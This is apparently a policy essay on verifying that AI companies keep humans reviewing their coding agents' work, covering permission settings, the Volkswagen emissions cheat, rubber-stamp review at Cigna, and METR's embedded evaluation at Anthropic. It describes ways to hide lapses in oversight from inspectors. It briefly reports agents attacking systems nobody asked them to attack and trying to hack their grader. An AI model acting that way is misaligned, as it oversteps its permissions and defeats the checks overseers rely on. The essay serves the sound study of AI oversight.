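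Sealed records would work less well in an office. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes them for AI agents. The records would include hashes of the agents' messages, their requests for human approval and the results of their actions. A blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, would hold proof that the records existed. The proposal's stated aim is only to make tampering with selected records evident. Its list of threats includes incomplete recording, unauthorised channels, unclear human approvals, and actions that differ from what the person approved.

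An attack is easier to count than an agent's work. It happens at a certain time and place, and the people attacked have good reason to report it, so the treaty body can compare reported attacks with the codes it holds. If an AI company hands over 400 sealed approvals for a Tuesday, nobody outside the company knows whether its coding agent made 400 changes that day or 4,000. The unit to count is also unclear, since an agent's afternoon of work might be one task, fifty edited files or a thousand commands.

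A company could approximate the weapons scheme by treating the start of each large training run as the equivalent of a shot. A glass box in the data centre would calculate a hash of the training code at that moment, and inspectors could compare it with the hash of the last version that engineers approved. Large runs are rare and conspicuous, so outsiders might notice one that lacked a hash. The method would miss whatever agents do between large runs, including most experiments.

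### A keystroke in a coding agent

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be "a deliberate design decision" rather than an inevitable result of its abilities. Coding agents are a clear example, because a setting can change how much human approval the same model needs. The table lists four of the six settings in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the current documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, and adds the human's role in each.

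| Setting | What the agent can do without asking | Where the human stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Read files in its working folders, and a few other steps | In the loop for most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands | On the loop for edits, in the loop for most other commands |
| Auto | Almost everything, while a second AI model reviews its actions | On the loop if the user is watching, otherwise out of it |
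| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with very few checks | On the loop if the user is watching, otherwise out of it |

A user of the terminal version can change the setting mid-session by pressing Shift+Tab, and a company can change it for everyone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Garner Health, a customer, used its central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

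Some of these changes would leave a trace. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that an organisation can keep its shared settings in version control, which records every change. An inspector could read that record. But individual developers can customise their own settings, so the shared file may not describe what most of them do.

Many users choose automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at people who had signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping). Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise,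 which amounts to a move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

The move away from manual approval, which was the default at the time, was gradual. A company that had promised to keep humans in the loop could break its promise in the same way, as its staff got used to the agent, without any manager deciding to. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

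In March 2026, Claude Code still asked for approval by default before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, though customers who had set their own default kept it. By then 25% of interactive sessions were already starting with permission checks bypassed. An inspector who visited a typical small customer in July and found the agent asking for approval would have described a default that Anthropic replaced weeks later, without the customer doing anything. Altmann feared that a government would similarly change its software after an inspection.

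Anthropic made the change partly because users were approving 97% of requests, often apparently by reflex, and because auto mode caught more dangerous commands than people did in the company's tests. Switching off manual approval may therefore make the agent safer, but it would still break a promise that a human will approve each action.

These figures come from the company that sells the agent, and they mostly describe ordinary customers who had made no commitment to human oversight. People can also review an agent's work without approving each command. Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro run the agent in auto mode, but their engineers review the finished changes. Auto mode is still relevant to AI companies because it is also the default for Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code. Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar automatic review mode, which interrupts the user at least once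 in only about 7% of chats.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen went further and automated the switch, so that its diesel cars complied during inspections and at almost no other time. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began designing a diesel engine in 2006 for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take effect. When those involved realised that they couldn't meet the limits and also attract enough buyers, they decided to cheat on the test.

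American regulators tested cars on rollers, using a published driving pattern. Volkswagen's software detected the pattern and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States between 2008 and 2015.

Volkswagen improved the cheat after the cars had passed. Some cars developed hardware faults around 2012, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in test mode. In 2014 the company changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. The new software also used the steering wheel's angle to recognise tests more reliably. Volkswagen issued it to existing cars as an update, telling regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

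The exposure began in March 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University published road measurements of cars that differed greatly from the results on rollers. Volkswagen gave regulators innocent technical explanations for over 18 months. It at first denied using such software, as the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported, and admitted it only in September 2015. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a timeline from the US Environmental Protection Agency, dates the formal notice of violation to 18 September. The admission was incomplete. In November, after a second notice about some larger engines from 2014 onwards, Volkswagen officials told the agency that all its US diesels with engines of that size had contained such software since 2009.

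Volkswagen's emissions cheating was exposed about seven years after the first of the cars was sold. For more than five of those years, nobody had published the road measurements that revealed it, and the rest were spent arguing about what the measurements meant. More tests on rollers wouldn't have helped, because the cars did comply on rollers. Revealing the difference required a test under ordinary conditions, and Volkswagen's settlement with the EPA requires the company to test cars in use with the same type of portable equipment that detected the cheating.

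An AI company could imitate Volkswagen without software that recognises an inspection, because its managers would know when the inspectors were coming. Outsiders also couldn't test the company's internal coding agent without its help, whereas the West Virginia researchers could drive a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust themselves. The case is also a reason to be less hopeful that one of 25 idle reviewers would talk. Prosecutors described a conspiracy that involved several engineers and managers and lasted nearly ten years, and the investigation that exposed it began with a road test.

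### Minutes to remove, months to rebuild

A company can end human review in minutes by changing a setting and giving the 25 engineers other work. If it has really done so, it can't return to full compliance within moments, as a Volkswagen could. It can change the setting back quickly, but by then the engineers may have left or be busy elsewhere, and the code they used to know will have changed.

Suppose the company goes 100 working days without review, while its agent makes 400 changes a day. That leaves 40,000 changes that nobody has read. At half an hour each, reading them would take 20,000 hours. The original 25 engineers can't do it, because new changes already fill their 200 hours a day. A second team of 25 would need:

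20,000 hours ÷ 200 hours a day = 100 working days.

With a second team of the same size, then, catching up takes as long as the lapse did. If hiring and training that team takes four months, which is only an assumption, the company is about nine months from full oversight. It could save time by ignoring the old changes, but its engineers would then be judging additions to software they didn't understand. They may also be out of practice, and by then managers will have planned their deadlines around an agent that doesn't wait for review.

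This slow return helps inspectors somewhat. If a company has dismissed its reviewers, two weeks' notice of a visit isn't long enough to replace them with people who know the code. An inspector could pick several changes from the previous month and ask the engineers why they accepted them. Good answers would be decent evidence of recent review, at least for those changes. A careful cheater would keep the whole team and let only some changes bypass it. It would still pay 25 salaries, so it would gain less, mainly from the agent spending less time waiting. But it could start and stop the bypassing within minutes, and the team would still be there to answer the inspector's questions.

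The asymmetry also endangers companies that want to comply. A company that suspects its rival of cheating can drop its own reviewers the same afternoon. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the company may need most of a year to restore its reviewers, and during that time the rival has good reason to drop its own.

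## Where is the evidence, and who may see it?

The evidence that a company has dropped human review would be in its own records, which would show who approved each change, how long they took and how often they refused. A suspicious rival could settle the matter by reading them, but the company keeps them on its own servers, and many concern AI systems that no outsider has ever used.

### Rules that wait for a release

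Companies often deploy AI systems internally before releasing them, and they never release some systems. Bodkin and colleagues name two recent models that companies used internally before release, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. During internal use, a model may write code, run experiments or help build its successor, and outsiders may not know it exists.

Some rules for AI, such as a requirement to run safety tests before a sale, apply only once a company releases a model. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and uses it to make 400 changes a day to its training software. In May the company replaces it with a better model that it helped to build, without ever having sold the old one. Over about 85 working days, the old model has made 34,000 changes to the software used to train its successor, and the testing rule has never applied to it. Bodkin and colleagues conclude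 that requirements of this kind don't address the risks of automated AI research. They add that recent high-profile incidents involved models that the companies hadn't publicly deployed.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers internal use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes its requirement that each large developer describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company can satisfy that duty by describing its approach, without telling outsiders how many of the 34,000 changes anyone had read.

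### What a company could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what effects this has. They are interested in the *oversight gap*, the difference between the oversight the research needs and what it gets. The measures most relevant to an oversight commitment cover high-stakes decisions, researchers' time, defects, and the actions AI systems may take without approval. The company would hold the data for all of these.

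Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey each time staff make a major decision, such as whether to start a large training run, how to divide computing power between teams, or whether to release a model. Researchers would state whether an AI system had proposed the options, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted more or less unchanged, and how, if at all, anyone had overseen it. A company could attach the questions to the sign-off for a training run. Honest answers would show when a person had signed off on a decision that an AI system had in effect made. But the answers depend on researchers' own judgement, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations.

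To measure review time, a company could install software that sorts the activity on researchers' screens into categories, including reviewing AI-generated work. At the company with 25 reviewers, a fall from 200 hours of review a day to 20 would be obvious. But if the agent's output doubled to 800 changes a day and the same engineers still read all day, the software would still show 200 hours, although each change would get 15 minutes instead of 30. Time records also can't capture how hard somebody is thinking, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, and employees may object to the tracking.

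To find out whether review does any good, which hours of review alone don't show, a company could randomly sample AI-generated work and record what kind of human review each piece received, which defects turned up, how serious they were and when staff found them. If carefully reviewed changes caused as much trouble in use as unreviewed ones, the review would be achieving little. This is probably the best evidence of the four, and Chan and colleagues expect it to take the most effort to collect.

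Defect counts can also be misleading. Suppose reviewed and unreviewed changes both contain 50 defects per 1,000 changes. If reviewers find 40 of the 50 in the changes they read, and only 10 of the 50 are found in the changes nobody read, the reviewed work looks four times as faulty as the unreviewed. Comparing companies is harder still, because one may count a quick glance as a review and another may count only a detailed audit.

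A permission list, the evidence closest to the promise, would state how much human approval a company requires for each action, such as changing production code, starting a training run or opening sensitive data. Companies that use agents have to make these choices anyway, so writing them down is fairly easy. If a company promised that a person would approve every training run, but its list allowed agents to start runs alone, an inspector would have found a violation. A list that requires approval is much weaker evidence that the company is keeping its promise, because managers may grant exceptions freely, people may approve requests with little scrutiny, and a developer may be able to change the setting easily.

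Inspectors would learn more by combining the measures. If a company's list requires approval for all 400 daily changes, and its time records show 20 hours of review a day, its engineers spend at most three minutes on the average change.

All this assumes that companies report their figures honestly. Chan and colleagues concede that outsiders may struggle to verify data that companies collect about themselves, and that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that independent organisations corroborate the results or run the surveys. Outsiders could start by using public sources to estimate a company's research headcount and how it divides its computing power, but a company could keep all its researchers and stop asking them to review anything. Outsiders can measure review directly only where it happens in public. Bodkin and colleagues did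 so for leading open-source AI projects, and found that code output had grown while human review comments per line had fallen.

Even a simple staff survey can be flawed. In a February 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of its employees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and recommended changes to future surveys.

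### Three percentages that don't compare

AI companies publish some figures on automation. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. In October, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Bodkin and colleagues also cite statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

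| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: 26% | Research and development work in which Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | Whether the person understood the work |
| Google DeepMind: about 88% | Code changes that needed a human to steer or contribute | How much the human did, and who handles research work other than code |
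| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google: 75% or more | New code that AI wrote | Whether anyone read it |

Under Anthropic's definition, a person supervises all of the 26% of tasks counted as led by AI. If an engineer at Google DeepMind corrected an agent's course in the same way, the resulting change would presumably belong in the 88% of code changes counted as steered by a human, not the remaining 12%. The same piece of work could therefore count as led by AI at one company and steered by a human at the other.

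Suppose a coding agent produces 100 changes in a week, each from a one-paragraph request. Engineers redirect the agent on 88 of them, accept the other 12 as written, and click "approve" on all 100. The company could truthfully report that AI wrote 100% of the code, that AI led 100% of the work, or that humans steered 88% of the changes. An outsider who had promised to match this company's level of oversight wouldn't know what that level was.

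Companies can also choose which threshold of AI involvement to report. On the same scale that has Claude leading 26% of Anthropic's work, AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90%. The share of code that AI writes is even less informative about oversight. Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 50% for Google, from its parent company's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025. That share could have risen to 75% whether engineers read every new line or none of them.

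OpenAI has published figures on how often people had to intervene when agents worked on tasks of different lengths, and these come closer to measuring oversight. Bodkin and colleagues consider intervention rates the closest available proxy for whether staff understand the work. But an engineer who interrupts an agent may have read its code and found a mistake, or may only have noticed that the program crashed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level for any of these figures at which it would slow down.

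### Why companies don't simply open their doors

Letting outsiders see the records behind published figures could make the figures less ambiguous, but rivals often refuse such access. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why. Two states could both save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but each would want to monitor the other because it would lose badly if it alone complied. Access sufficient to prove compliance may also expose secrets, such as where the weapons are and how to defeat them. When one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they can't make a deal even if both would prefer one. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

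Suppose a rival would need to read at least a random tenth of an AI company's approval logs to trust it, but the company fears that showing more than a hundredth would reveal its research plans. No level of access would satisfy both.

Chan and colleagues' sensitivity ratings suggest that the problem is serious for oversight. They rate staff surveys on productivity and scores on standard tests of research ability as low in sensitivity, but the survey of high-stakes decisions as high, because the answers would reveal a company's strategy. Defect records and permission lists get "moderate to high". A defect record could reveal where oversight fails, and a permission list would help an attacker find actions that nobody checks. Time records are a partial exception, at "low to moderate", though detailed ones could reveal a company's priorities.

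Some evidence is safer to share than this suggests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies need to see one another's safety practices in enough detail to copy them and learn whether they work. Competitors find it very hard, socially and legally, to exchange such details in private, so they learn mainly from what others publish. A company loses little if a rival copies its review procedure, which may make everyone safer, but it could lose a great deal if the rival copied its training methods. The same record often contains both. For example, a log entry might state that an engineer spent 22 minutes on a change and then approved it, which is harmless to share, but also describe the change, which may reveal how the company trains its models.

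### Evaluators inside the company

One way around the trade-off is to show the records to someone who isn't a rival. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier AI company take in embedded evaluators, a team of outsiders with ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei called this "the key step for *verifiability*" of any commitment to slow down, and compared it to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to it unilaterally and asked governments to require it of other companies.

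Amodei gave two reasons for urgency. AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of agents at OpenAI had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It wanted evaluators to see that information and share "reasoned conclusions"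 about it. One of its conditions for independence was that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company.

OpenAI accepted an independent auditor or evaluator when it signed the White House Accord. It had already let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, test the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a summary of that three-week exercise, which found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected the deployed system, but METR hadn't verified this. METR's home page lists a similar test of Anthropic's monitoring.

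Tests like these are especially useful for checking oversight because they produce new evidence. A company can describe its monitoring at length without knowing what it would miss, and a tester can look for those gaps by trying to get something past it. A tester who leaves after three weeks can't easily confirm that the repairs hold, which is an argument for placing someone at the company permanently.

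In the example above, an evaluator embedded in the company could read a tenth of the logs on the rival's behalf without passing the company's secrets to the rival. The rival would then have to trust the evaluator's account of the logs. How much trust that account deserves depends on what the evaluator could see, what it may publish, and whether it can risk annoying its host.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

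The best test so far is an assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not whether people still oversaw that research. The work began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, and ended on 29 October. METR supplied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute figures, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

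METR had a lot of access, but less than an employee has. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. It did learn when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. If a model was never released, that date may be the only way to place it on a timeline, and outsiders who watch only product launches would miss it.

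METR's central conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

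The estimate was rather fragile. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggested this drop might have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a true rate near 1.3 or 3 times the old one, and not all of its team agreed on the central conclusion.

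METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because coding each idea took a day or two, but that AI now let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

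Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could state that a redaction existed and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The items it couldn't discuss included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a post that Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report.

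Anthropic also limited the scope of the work. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. An embedded evaluator would have to do a similar check to verify a promise about pacing or oversight.

### What inside access caught

METR's access was most clearly useful for comparing Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version, which METR also read, was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2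 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for automated research in similar terms. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the threshold is based on compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. No outsider could have found this by testing a public model or reading the public report. An oversight commitment could fail in a similar way if a company said publicly that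 humans review "most" changes but privately estimated the share at 51%.

The review also counts against the suspicion that METR is too friendly to criticise Anthropic. In September, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued that METR wasn't independent, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standards of independence for accountants. In the November assessment, METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without such a conflict had reviewed this person's work.

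METR's criticism of both the February and the August risk reports suggests that social ties haven't silenced it. Its lack of authority is a stronger objection. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, but it does need access, and it noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies grant access in future. The comparison with banks fails here, because a bank that dislikes its supervisor's findings can't ask the supervisor to leave. Other companies' arrangements with METR have the same weakness. According to a summary on backlist, a site that collects links, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, and each could approve which non-public evidence appeared.

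### What a rival could learn from the published version

A rival that read METR's assessment would learn that Anthropic was speeding up, that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and that AI assistance probably was. It would also learn that AI alone couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The rival wouldn't learn which techniques had worked, so the redactions seem to have protected what Anthropic most wanted to keep secret.

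The rival gets a good reason to go faster and almost no information about whether Anthropic's engineers still review what their agents do, which is close to the worst combination for keeping an agreement together. News coverage also left out some of the qualifications. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) described Anthropic in its summary as developing its AI systems "twice as quickly as last year", without METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

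Evaluators can sometimes publish more. Cotra, who helped with METR's earlier report on the Hugging Face incident, wants evaluators to release as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as its authors can, even though METR withheld its prompts and code. But that report described what agents had done in one incident, while the Anthropic assessment depended on how quickly a company's methods were improving, which would be valuable information for competitors.

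Evidence about human review probably falls between these cases. Suppose an evaluator reported that engineers had spent at least ten minutes on 430 of 500 changes drawn at random. That would reveal very little about how the company trains its models, though the total number of changes might show rivals how productive its agents are. The evaluator would need enough staff to examine the changes themselves as well as the time stamps. Two and a half people working eight hours a day could examine 40 changes a day for half an hour each. If they did nothing else for 11 weeks, they could examine 2,200 of the 22,000 changes that an agent makes in that time at 400 a day. A tenth would be plenty for a random sample, provided that the company let them draw it from all 22,000.

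## When is the human in the loop only in name?

An evaluator who checks a random sample of changes may find that a human approved every one, and must then work out how much review was behind those approvals. A company's engineers can keep approving every change while reviewing them less carefully, and the company can begin to partly break its commitment in this way without anyone deciding to cheat.

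### From thirty minutes to three

If an agent makes 400 changes a day and 25 engineers review them, each engineer has 16 changes to read and, in an eight-hour day, half an hour for each. If the agent's output rises tenfold and the company hires nobody, each engineer has 160 changes to read and three minutes for each. Keeping the half-hour reviews would take 250 engineers. A company that doesn't want to pay for that many can cope in several ways, and each leaves different records.

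| How the company copes | What an engineer does in eight hours | What the records show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less time per change | Looks at 160 changes for three minutes each | 160 approvals, about three minutes apart |
| Approval in batches | Reads a summary of 20 changes, approves them with one click, and does this eight times | 160 approvals in eight clusters |
| Fewer changes classed as needing review | Reviews 16 changes for half an hour each, while 144 "routine" ones take effect unread | 16 approvals, and a new definition of "routine" |

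Of the three, reclassifying changes is the easiest for an inspector to spot, because someone has to rewrite a rule. The other two are harder to spot because the approval rate stays at 100%.

Workload alone can produce this result. If output grows tenfold over a year, or about 21% a month, the time to review each change falls from 30 minutes to just under 25 after one month and to less than ten by the sixth. Chan and colleagues describe other ways oversight can shrink unintentionally. Time pressure makes people careless, and researchers who no longer do the hands-on work lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. Chan and colleagues add that automation could free researchers from routine tasks and give them more time for oversight, but that researchers might spend that time making models more capable instead.

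Some people at the leading companies say that they or their colleagues have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", thought people had still been reading the code one to one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, placed Anthropic in July 2026 at a stage of AI adoption in which people manage by exception. These are individuals' remarks, not measurements of how much code anyone reads, but engineers have little reason to exaggerate how seldom they check their own work.

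### Why reviewers accept what the machine suggests

Even a reviewer with enough time may accept a machine's suggestion when other available information contradicts it, a tendency called *automation bias*. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors in Pakistan worked through written cases with a chatbot's suggestions. Doctors who got deliberately wrong suggestions in half of the cases scored over ten percentage points lower than doctors who got only correct ones, even though all of them had taken a course on using AI. Some of that gap probably comes from correct suggestions helping the other group, so it overstates the harm from trusting wrong ones.

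Working with AI may also erode the skills that review requires. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired their conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, without a significant average gain in efficiency. Experienced reviewers may lose less than these learners did. Some evidence suggests that companies can counter automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less.

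Rules that require human oversight rarely require anyone to check whether the humans can do the job. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. Green argued that the policies therefore give false reassurance and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. When an algorithm's output is wrong, the official who approved it can take the blame instead of the people who chose the algorithm.

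Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that its proposed human oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. If the same rule applied to oversight commitments, a company couldn't count its engineers' approvals as oversight until it had shown that the engineers catch faults. It could plant known faults among the agent's changes and report how many the engineers refused. That would be much better evidence than a count of approvals, provided the engineers didn't know which changes were planted.

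### How outsiders found out

The best-documented case of nominal oversight is at the health insurer Cigna. Many American states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

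Cigna's system, PxDx, compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for that diagnosis. The system flagged mismatches, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the list, said that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

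A patient couldn't have discovered this from a denial letter, because a doctor had signed it. One patient, himself a doctor, suspected from his letter's vague wording that nobody had taken much care. The proof came from former Cigna staff, who talked anonymously, and from corporate documents the journalists saw, including a spreadsheet of how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled. Cigna sent its directors such scorecards every month. One director had rejected 121,000 claims in two months. By then the system was more than ten years old.

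Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It declined to give details.

An AI company may keep similar productivity figures for its engineers, and an evaluator should ask for them. Managers collect these figures to run the business, so the figures are less likely than a compliance report to make the company look better than it is.

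The evidence about Israel's targeting in Gaza is much more disputed. In April 2024, +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using an AI-based system called Lavender to identify people to assassinate (Fortune, 2024). One of their sources said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and typically spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (Longreads, 2024).

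In its response to the Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict over what Lavender does, but less over how people reviewed its output, because the IDF described its rules and the source described what staff did. An analyst who spent 20 seconds on a target could still formally comply with a rule requiring an independent examination.

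In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia wrote that nobody can fully judge the claims about the army's use of AI unless it gives access to its systems. But Sylvia thought the large number of targets struck supported the view that people weren't thoroughly analysing each one. According to *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), the army doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Similarly, an outsider could compare an AI company's approvals with the hours spent reviewing them, but only if the company disclosed both numbers.

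Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud, and said that its employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this human role was not much more than "a purely symbolic act". The drivers had no leaked documents or insiders, but the court expected Uber to explain itself, and Uber hadn't shown that its employees were qualified to judge the cases or that anyone had spoken to the drivers. An oversight commitment could likewise require the company to prove that review was real, and treat missing proof as a violation. However, an honest company with poor records would fail too.

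### What the law expects of the human

The Amsterdam court was applying the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement counted, an organisation could avoid the restriction by having someone click "approve". European regulators therefore call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

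In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It noted that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

This suggests that a useful test of an oversight commitment is how often reviewers disagree with the machine's proposals, though frequent agreement doesn't show whether they are reviewing carefully. If 1% of an agent's changes are faulty, a perfect reviewer who sees 160 changes a day will refuse one or two, but a reviewer who reads nothing could refuse as many at random. Only checking whether the refused changes were faulty would distinguish the two reviewers.

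Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling, the automated assessment of personal characteristics, produced the decision. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful. The Act itself sets no minimum for how much time the reviewer must spend or how much they must understand, so it leaves much the same gap as the talks on meaningful human control of weapons.

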